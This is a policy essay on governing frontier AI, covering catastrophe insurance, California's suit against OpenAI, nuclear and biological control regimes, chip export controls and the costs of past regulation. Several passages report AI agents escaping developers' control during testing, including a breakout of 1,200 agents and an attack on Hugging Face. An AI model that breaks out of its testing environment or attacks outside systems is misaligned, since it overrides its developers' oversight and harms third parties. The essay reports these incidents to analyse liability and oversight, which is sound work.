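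Insurance also depends on customers not all having accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their losses are independent, it can expect about 10 claims a year, or $100 million, and will very rarely have more than 20. If the customers all rely on one AI model instead, and it has a 1 percent chance each year of failing for all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year. But the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

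A shared second layer would also be harder to fund for AI, because the cost would be split among only a handful of frontier developers rather than 95 reactors. If ten developers had to provide $200 billion, each would owe $20 billion, twice OpenAI's quarterly revenue. In the U.S., *Senate Hearing 107-666* raised doubts about whether even reactor owners could pay after an accident. AI developers might find it harder still to pay if governments responded to a disaster by shutting down their models.

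It is reasonable to make a developer pay when its own agents break into a hospital's computers, but it is less obvious that it should pay whenever criminals use its model to do so. Making it pay would give it a strong reason to watch for misuse. A developer that has published its model's weights can't watch for misuse, so insurers might refuse to cover it. Their refusal would be sensible for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but far too harsh for most others.

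Victims may also be unable to prove whose model was used. The source of a nuclear meltdown is clear, but an attacker may use several AI models and leave no trace of any of them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug without proving which of them had made the pills her mother took. Each maker's liability depended on its share of the market. A common fund for AI could likewise pay victims who can't prove whose model was used, but it would charge careful and careless developers alike.

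*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers may argue over what counts as an "AI incident". Trout would settle this with a definition based on, for example, the size of the loss or the kind of weapon involved. That definition would determine whether a developer's liability is unlimited or capped.

### What insurers and lawmakers were doing in late 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies six tests of whether a risk is insurable, including whether losses occur at random, whether losses have an upper limit, and whether customers can afford the premium. Many existing insurance policies don't mention AI, so an insurer could have to pay for AI accidents that it didn't account for when setting premiums.

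Some insurers have responded by leaving AI out of their coverage. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Other insurers sell new policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbots' mistakes. These policies suit a bank whose chatbot misquotes an interest rate. Cover for AI developers is small compared with the harm they might do. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than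 a thousandth of the $500 billion in the example.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) therefore proposes layers like those of Price-Anderson, with private companies paying first and the government covering the excess. Promising this coverage in advance would discourage insurers from suddenly withdrawing, and the government could demand security measures and premiums in return. Governments usually end up helping disaster victims anyway, so without premiums, taxpayers would be insuring developers for free.

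No compulsory insurance system for very large AI harms exists yet. California's and New York's laws on frontier models impose fines but don't require insurance. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, lets people claim for injuries and damage from defective software, including AI, without proving carelessness. It doesn't require insurance either, so victims can still collect only what the developer has.

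### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment with known weaknesses. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its central argument is that the public shouldn't have to bear an externality, the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments.

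According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other labs have disclosed similar breakouts, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. OpenAI's own account of the warnings its staff missed also supports the state's claim that the company could have foreseen the attack.

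California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant only $200,000. A court might instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total far larger.

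Public nuisance is the claim that matters most for large harms. This old doctrine lets a government ask a court to stop a hazard to the community before a catastrophe happens, so OpenAI's limited assets matter less than they would in a suit for damages afterwards.

Courts have disagreed about how far the doctrine extends to dangerous products. Local governments in California used it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. These lawsuits can also be very slow. The lead paint case took 19 years, while OpenAI releases new models every few months.

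## What do nuclear and biological controls teach about the most dangerous models?

No court or insurer could compensate the victims of a nuclear war or a man-made epidemic. Governments have therefore tried to prevent most people from getting the means to cause one, and scientists have sometimes limited their own experiments. Many proposals for the most dangerous AI models copy one of these efforts.

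### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, a group advising the US State Department proposed that no country should own the means of making an atomic bomb. Its members, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not stop governments from cheating. Instead, a new United Nations body would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

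Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, made it much tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet Union proposed instead to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and let each country punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

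*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival.

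The order of the steps was also a problem. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrecy about its scientific progress and its secrecy about its uranium. In his comparison, Baruch wanted to see both cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

American officials also felt little urgency, because they expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviets lacked both the industry and the good uranium they needed. People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Any country that leads in AI could likewise underestimate how soon its rivals will catch up.

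In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a RAND study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think rivals will likewise reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The warning is persuasive, but the explanation is incomplete if Stalin would have refused a fairer offer too.

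### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better

In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Much of the credit usually goes to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated as tacit partners, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

The treaty required much less of the two superpowers than the Baruch Plan had. They kept their weapons, promised not to share them, and agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

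The treaty was only partly successful. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. By one count, seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from other causes, such as American promises to defend allies, which gave countries like West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs.

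Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share a view of what a stable balance would look like. Nuclear history gives some reason for that doubt. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country that can be sure of retaliating gains little from more bombs, but nobody has identified a point at which more capable AI stops being useful. This makes it harder for two rivals to agree that they both have enough AI capability.

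### How inspectors keep track of uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't turn nuclear fuel into weapons. It concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right kind is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the process, known as safeguards:

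1. The country declares its nuclear sites and their layouts, apart from mines and a few other exceptions.
2. Each site's operator keeps accounts of how much material every area holds and what moves in or out.
3. The agency puts seals on stored containers and installs cameras, so that inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit.
4. Inspectors come every month, every three months or every year, depending on how quickly the material could become a bomb. They also make some visits at random.
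5. If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation or a recount. It can report a serious case to the UN Security Council, but governments decide what to do about it.

The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a skilled team could build a bomb with an eighth to a half as much.

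Suppose the operator of a plant that stores 200 cans of plutonium wants to steal 8 kilograms. If the operator empties a few cans, inspectors will notice when they quickly weigh every can. If the operator takes 80 grams from each of 100 cans, quick weighing may miss the loss, but precise measurements of just four random cans have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one that is short. The agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection with the most sensitive material.

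This works well at the sites that countries declare. According to Baker, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the treaty's standard safeguards. Countries that cheated did so elsewhere. After the Gulf War of 1991, the world learned that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret sites.

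The agency then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. But many countries haven't adopted it, and inspectors still rely on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. They also can't enforce anything. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

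### Counting chips instead

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both turn a scarce input into something powerful through a long and expensive process. Outsiders might be able to monitor frontier training because it takes place in large data centres that use a lot of electricity.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. Each item on the list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

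The table shows how each safeguard might apply to chips.

| Nuclear safeguard | Equivalent for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries declare their nuclear sites | They declare their large data centres | Mostly, because large sites are hard to hide |
| Operators account for all their material | Owners register chips by serial number | Yes for new chips, less easily for those already sold |
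| Seals and cameras protect stored material | Seals and cameras show that nobody has moved or altered a chip | Partly, because a chip can do forbidden work without moving |
| Inspectors measure the material | Inspectors read a secure log of what each chip has done | Only if engineers can make such logs reliable and private |
| 8 kilograms of plutonium triggers concern | A set amount of computing triggers concern | Poorly, because the dangerous amount keeps changing |
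| Swabs reveal secret nuclear work | None | No, because computing leaves no particles behind |

Suppose a treaty required inspectors to catch any secret training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 29,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days. If better methods halved the computing needed for the same abilities every year, then after three years a developer would need only about 3,600 chips to reach those abilities in the same time. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the number of chips would keep falling, so a treaty on chips would need a limit that officials could lower quickly.

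Chips are also easier to smuggle than uranium, because radiation detectors at ports can't find them. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months.

Baker thinks these problems could become manageable with two preparations. Engineers would need a secure and affordable way to check a chip's work without exposing its owner's secrets, and governments would need to set up a modest inspection system that they could strengthen later. Arms control offers a precedent for protecting secrets. When American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, soft covers hid the warheads' design but not their number.

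Even a perfect log would show only how much computing a developer had used and perhaps what kind of training it had done. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the resulting model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance.

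### Nothing goes missing when someone copies a model

The comparison with uranium is weakest once a model exists. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places, so an inventory can show that some is missing. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original or any chips, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

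Sastry and colleagues add that plans for a nuclear bomb are of limited use without uranium or plutonium. But someone with stolen or published model weights can skip training, the hardest and most expensive part, and running a model takes far less computing than training it. Chip controls therefore have to come with strong protection for the weights of dangerous models.

Even after a model leaks, the supply of chips limits how many copies someone can run. A criminal with a few chips could ask a stolen model for advice, but would need a large supply to run as many agents as the 1,200 that broke out while OpenAI was testing them in July 2026.

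### What the critics get right

The critics whose arguments Hatz collects point to AI's many uses, its private developers, its speed, and governments' disagreement about the danger. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the nuclear comparison raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

AI's many uses make it difficult to govern, but nuclear technology never had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses either. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observes that most nuclear crises were disputes about where to draw that line, and that governments settled it through long negotiation. They adopted the controls they could agree on, which weren't always the most reliable.

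Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems. Private companies run many nuclear plants, and their governments require them to keep the records that the IAEA needs.

The objection about speed is much harder to answer. Full safeguards under the treaty began in the early 1970s, but the Additional Protocols that fixed their main weakness began only in the late 1990s. An AI treaty that took 25 years to correct would be useless for most of that time.

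The most serious objection may be the lack of agreement about the danger, because a government that doesn't fear a technology has little reason to let foreign inspectors in. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the political support for international control in 1946 partly to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the experience of the Second World War. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and it would be foolish to wait for one.

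The best reply to the critics is that governments can control chips even where they can't control software. But Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may do more to delay people's access to dangerous abilities than to prevent it, because the same abilities get cheaper over time. Governments could use the delay to strengthen computer security and prepare for epidemics.

### The pause at Asilomar

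Biologists had no scarce material like uranium to control, so they began by controlling experiments. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he put it off. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

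About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They also agreed to put off a few experiments. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be sued if something went wrong, and by several accounts this helped persuade the doubters.

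In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them within three years, as evidence built up that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Asilomar is a good example of starting cautiously and loosening the rules as knowledge improves.

The pause also covered only a few kinds of experiment and asked scientists to wait only months. Most of these scientists depended on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. AI developers don't depend on such grants, so an AI pause would have to be enforced some other way.

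International controls on biology have been much weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections, which might have uncovered the Soviet Union's secret programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. An AI treaty that required software inspections could fail for the same reasons, which is another argument for starting with chips.

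### From biosafety levels to AI safety levels

Laboratories now use four biosafety levels. The microbe and the planned work determine the level, and the laboratory must have that level's precautions in place before the work begins. In September 2023 Anthropic adapted this system for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses "AI Safety Levels" to tie a model's safeguards to its dangerous abilities.

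| Level | Laboratory hazard | Laboratory precautions | Anthropic's 2023 description of the AI hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Ordinary bench, hand-washing | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program |
| 2 | Germs of moderate danger, such as salmonella | Limited access, enclosed cabinets for work that could release droplets | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine |
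| 3 | Germs that can cause deadly disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Enclosed cabinets, air that flows inward | A much higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
| 4 | Deadly germs that often have no treatment, such as Ebola | Full-body suits with their own air, or fully sealed cabinets | Not yet defined |

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with risk ratings from low to critical, and Google DeepMind published its own dangerous capability levels in May 2024.

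These policies have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon. The company tightened security and added filters, which cost money and sometimes block harmless questions.

But the companies copied the levels without the institutions around them. Federal health agencies write the American biosafety manual. Under the NIH rules, a local committee that includes at least two outsiders reviews experiments with recombinant DNA. Government inspectors visit laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, where breaking the rules can be a crime. An AI company writes its own levels, decides which one its model has reached, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

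A company can also change its own rules when they become inconvenient. About a week before Anthropic first applied its third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to hold back models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic said it made little sense to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead.

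That explanation is reasonable, but a tuberculosis laboratory doesn't face the same problem, because its rivals have to follow the same rules. California fines AI developers that break their safety plans, but that doesn't solve the problem because a developer may rewrite its plan. The proposal for federal examiners inside AI companies would go further by having agencies set the hazard levels.

Biologists usually know what a germ does before they order it, but a developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it. An outside body would therefore have to set levels that include precautions for training, based on a cautious forecast of the model's abilities. Outside rules also do not prevent every accident. In 2014 a US government laboratory may have exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax after failing to kill the samples properly, though nobody fell ill.

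Asilomar's idea of using weakened bacteria deserves more attention because it protects people even after the bacteria escape. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with AI by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models ended up with much less knowledge of the subject, and it was hard to add even with long further training. Filtering the data is therefore one of the few precautions that would still work after someone copied a model's weights, although the models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a question.

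### International control in late 2026

American chip export rules are the nearest thing to non-proliferation for AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The policy has been unsteady. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

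Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. If that is right, chip controls can delay a rival considerably without stopping it.

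These rules differ from the Non-Proliferation Treaty because China never agreed to them and gets nothing in return. No inspectors check how Chinese companies use the chips they have, and the rules give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. In that respect they repeat the mistake that Boudreaux and colleagues see in the Baruch Plan. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would offer countries something in return for joining. Members would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict chips only for countries that stayed outside.

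Nobody has yet created the AI agency that Sam Altman suggested, and no international body can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss it, but neither has these powers. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

An agency with full powers would probably take years to create, since the IAEA did not open until 12 years after Hiroshima. But its first safeguards covered only research reactors, and Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. AI governance could start in a similar way, with an international register of new advanced chips. The few companies that make them could record each buyer, and inspectors could visit a random sample of data centres to check that the chips were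 still there.

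## How much benefit have past rules cost?

People who want light rules for AI also argue from history, citing the internet, which grew enormously while the US government mostly refrained from regulating it, and the phone apps and nuclear reactors that companies might have built under lighter regulation. A rule that prevents harm can also prevent something useful, as slow drug approval has done, and that loss is easy to overlook because the useful thing never existed.

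### The internet policy of 1997

In December 1992 Al Gore, soon to be vice president, wanted the federal government to build the country's new high-capacity networks and later hand them to private industry. Within five years the administration was arguing that private companies should lead, a change that a history by Simon calls "an extraordinary turnabout". In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles:

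1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments have to act, they should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
4. Governments should not assume that the rules for telephones, radio and television fit the internet.
5. The same legal principles should apply across borders.

President Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles in a 1997 directive (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). His officials thought online business was changing so fast that many rules would be out of date before they took effect. They thought online commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by 2000. Americans now spend more than a trillion dollars a year in online shops.

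Restraint didn't necessarily cause that growth. The internet was already expanding quickly before 1997, and it also spread quickly in countries with stricter rules. Sweden and the Netherlands had to apply a 1995 European data protection law, yet by 2005 a larger share of people were online there than in the United States. But most of the largest internet companies were American, as supporters of restraint would expect.

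The policy was also less hands-off than people remember. The Clinton White House wanted new laws on electronic contracts, stronger copyright treaties and action against fraud, and Section 230 was itself a law.

The Clinton administration promised to reconsider its approach to online privacy if the industry failed to regulate itself. Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998, and in 2000 the Federal Trade Commission concluded that self-regulation had fallen short and asked for a general law on online privacy. By then many companies depended on collecting data and had good reason to oppose such a law. Nobody was obliged to keep the administration's promise, and Congress never passed a general law.

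### What could early regulators have known?

The California report on frontier AI treats the early internet as a missed chance to fix security while that was still easy. Milton Mueller rejects this history in his Internet Governance Project review of the report's March 2025 draft. The draft relied partly on a 1976 article about computer crime. Engineers had not yet settled the internet protocol then, and the Bell telephone monopoly was still in place. Anyone trying to secure the future internet would have had to guess which network would win and what people would do with it.

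Mueller also thinks early controls would have served those who were already powerful. Telephone companies would have protected their revenue, and authoritarian governments would have tried to keep out unwelcome information. He cites as evidence the failure of OSI, a government-backed set of network standards, and the success of the protocols that the internet's engineers already had running.

Mueller is right about 1976, but his argument is weaker for 1988, when a student's program disabled or slowed part of the network. By then there were specific flaws in widely used software, and the network was still small. Mueller accepts that people can act on problems three or four years ahead, which in AI covers several generations of models. Requirements to test and disclose also need less foresight than rules about design, because their purpose is to find out what the problems are.

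Mueller would regulate particular uses of AI, such as flight control, instead of the models. In early 2025, he saw no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" in areas such as malicious software. The later break-in at Hugging Face makes that view harder to believe.

### The apps that disappeared

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see and delete it, and let regulators fine companies up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps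 then fell by 47 percent.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of total use. The missing new apps could matter much more, because developers can rarely tell which apps will succeed. About 50 of every 1,000 new apps reached 100,000 installations within a year. When the number of new apps fell by 47 percent, the number that reached this threshold fell by 40 percent, or 20 of those 50. That is much closer to the loss of about 24 we would expect if developers couldn't predict success at all than to the loss of none we would expect if they could predict it perfectly and dropped only the failures.

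To estimate what users lost, the researchers used a model in which a number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one app can replace another. If a random 47.2 percent of apps vanish, users keep roughly this share of their benefit:

(1 − 0.472)^(1 − σ)

When σ is 1, every app has a perfect replacement and users lose nothing. Janßen and colleagues estimated σ at 0.36, which by this shortcut means users keep about 66 percent of the benefit. In their full model, users keep 68 percent and lose 32 percent. The loss falls to 17.5 percent if developers can predict an app's success slightly, and to about 13 percent if apps are much closer substitutes than estimated. All of these estimates are for the long run, when every app from before the law has gone.

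The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. Among apps with developers in the EU, 42 percent left within a year, compared with 38 to 50 percent in each of six countries outside the EU. The researchers take this to mean that the law affected developers everywhere, but the pattern would look the same if something else had caused the exits.

A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes the loss of apps to Google, which was clearing out old and low-quality apps at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, nearly two months before the law took effect, while the number of apps in Apple's store stayed constant that spring. The critique's explanation also has a gap, because Google's deadlines for meeting its new technical standard fell in August and November 2018, after many of the apps had gone.

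The critique weakens the finding about new apps less, since their number also fell by about half in Apple's store. But Apple had begun to reject apps built from templates in 2017, which may explain part of the fall. The most direct evidence against the law is the researchers' survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the law probably did deprive users of some good apps, but nobody knows how many.

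The estimated loss also leaves out the privacy people gained. Janßen and colleagues value that separately at $1 to $11 per user per year, against a loss of about $29. But the $29 depends on an estimate of how users respond to prices, and the researchers have little confidence in that estimate. The privacy figure counts only a small drop in the average number of sensitive permissions apps request, from 1.42 to 1.32. It excludes the value of the right to delete data and of the law's effects on banks, employers and hospitals.

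Many firms build products on foundation models, and nobody can predict which products will prove valuable, so even a modest compliance cost for every firm could prevent some very good ones. For AI, this unpredictability matters more than exactly how much benefit was lost to past rules. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the cost of an audit won't determine whether they do. So if either the developer or the firms using its model could take a precaution, it is usually better to assign it to the developer.

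### Why nuclear plants became expensive

Many people blame safety rules for the high cost of American nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even within each of four standard designs, where practice should have made later plants cheaper.

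In a breakdown of 61 kinds of cost, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase for one common design between 1976 and 1987. Regulation caused part of that 72 percent, but not all of it. A federal cost database of the time listed the causes as the rapid growth of safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, poor planning, and low morale among workers.

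To separate these causes, the researchers studied the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. For each material, the model works roughly like this:

cost = volume × (price of the material + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)

Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete that workers installed per hour in nuclear construction fell by about half, which roughly doubled the labour cost of each cubic metre. Workers' output fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in construction generally.

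The cost of a nuclear plant's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and checks that slowed work on site, and another 30 percent to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from work slowing for other reasons. In a survey at six plants, for example, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of workers' unproductive time.

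The 30 percent figure for safety checks can't be applied to a whole plant, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of the total. The figure may also be too low, since some of the redesign was meant to improve safety. The study does not estimate how many accidents the rules prevented, or the harm from pollution if power companies burned more coal because reactors were expensive.

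Nuclear plants can be built under strict safety rules without steeply rising costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that costs were stable in Japan from 1980 to 2011, and that French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model. Changing the requirements while a plant is half built seems especially expensive. An AI law could avoid a similar problem by applying major new duties only to models whose training has not begun, except in an emergency.

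### Aviation and the value of trust

Commercial aviation has grown under some of the strictest safety rules in any industry. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, while the risk of dying on a flight fell sharply. Aviation companies had asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought flying could not become a large business without them, and Congress authorized such rules in the Air Commerce Act of 1926.

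Jet engines and rising incomes would have increased air travel anyway. In 1978 Congress also removed its controls on fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and competition helped make flying cheaper. Aviation therefore shows that an industry can grow under strict safety rules, but not that the rules caused the growth. It also suggests that a government can remove one kind of rule and keep another.

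Safety rules might cause growth by giving buyers confidence. Suppose half of all AI tools for reading medical scans work. A hospital gains $1 million from a tool that works and loses $2 million from one that doesn't. If it can't tell them apart, buying one loses $500,000 on average, so it buys none. Now suppose that a reliable test costs $100,000 and that only tools that pass may be sold. Sellers have to test two tools on average to find one that works, so even if they pass on the full $200,000, the hospital still gains $800,000.

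The Clinton White House made a similar argument in 1997, when it expected people to avoid routine business online unless they were confident that their data was safe. For AI, the argument is strongest for cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks. Distrust can't be keeping most consumers away, because so many people already use ChatGPT.

All of this evidence on cause and effect is weak. The United States adopted its internet policy once, the GDPR reached developers nearly everywhere at the same time, and reactors and airliners changed along with their rules. AI laws will be hard to study for similar reasons. If California makes OpenAI test a model more thoroughly, people in Ohio will use the same model, so they can't serve as a comparison group. Rules about how a chatbot treats users in one state should be easier to evaluate, unless companies apply them everywhere.

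### Rules that protect large companies

Complying with a rule can cost about the same whatever a company's size. If the lawyers and paperwork cost $5 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.01 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying in 2018, when Facebook was facing new regulation, that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one might find it harder.

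There is some evidence that the GDPR favored large technology suppliers over smaller ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect in May 2018, and that Google gained market share. The drop in suppliers had disappeared by the end of that year.

However, large companies don't always want regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal for an AI body modelled on FINRA. But Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A big company's support is a reason to examine a rule closely, but it doesn't prove that the rule is bad.

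Legislators have several ways to limit the damage to smaller companies.

| Device | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Duties apply only above a set revenue or amount of computing | Companies stay just below it, or a small company builds something dangerous |
| Expiry date | The rule ends unless legislators renew it | They renew it out of habit, or let a useful rule lapse |
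| Staged duties | Cheap duties come first and expensive ones later | Companies lobby to postpone each stage |
| Review after a fixed time | Officials must assess the rule and suggest changes | Nobody has collected the data they need |

Luis Garicano and colleagues (2016) found that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin. Increasing a company's duties gradually as it grows would weaken the incentive to stay small. AI laws also need more than one kind of threshold. Paperwork requirements can sensibly depend on revenue, but duties meant to address the gravest dangers should depend on what a model can do.

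An expiry date doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will rethink a rule. In 1998, Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Lawmakers can also delay duties that are due to take effect in stages, as the EU proposed to do with its rules on high-risk AI.

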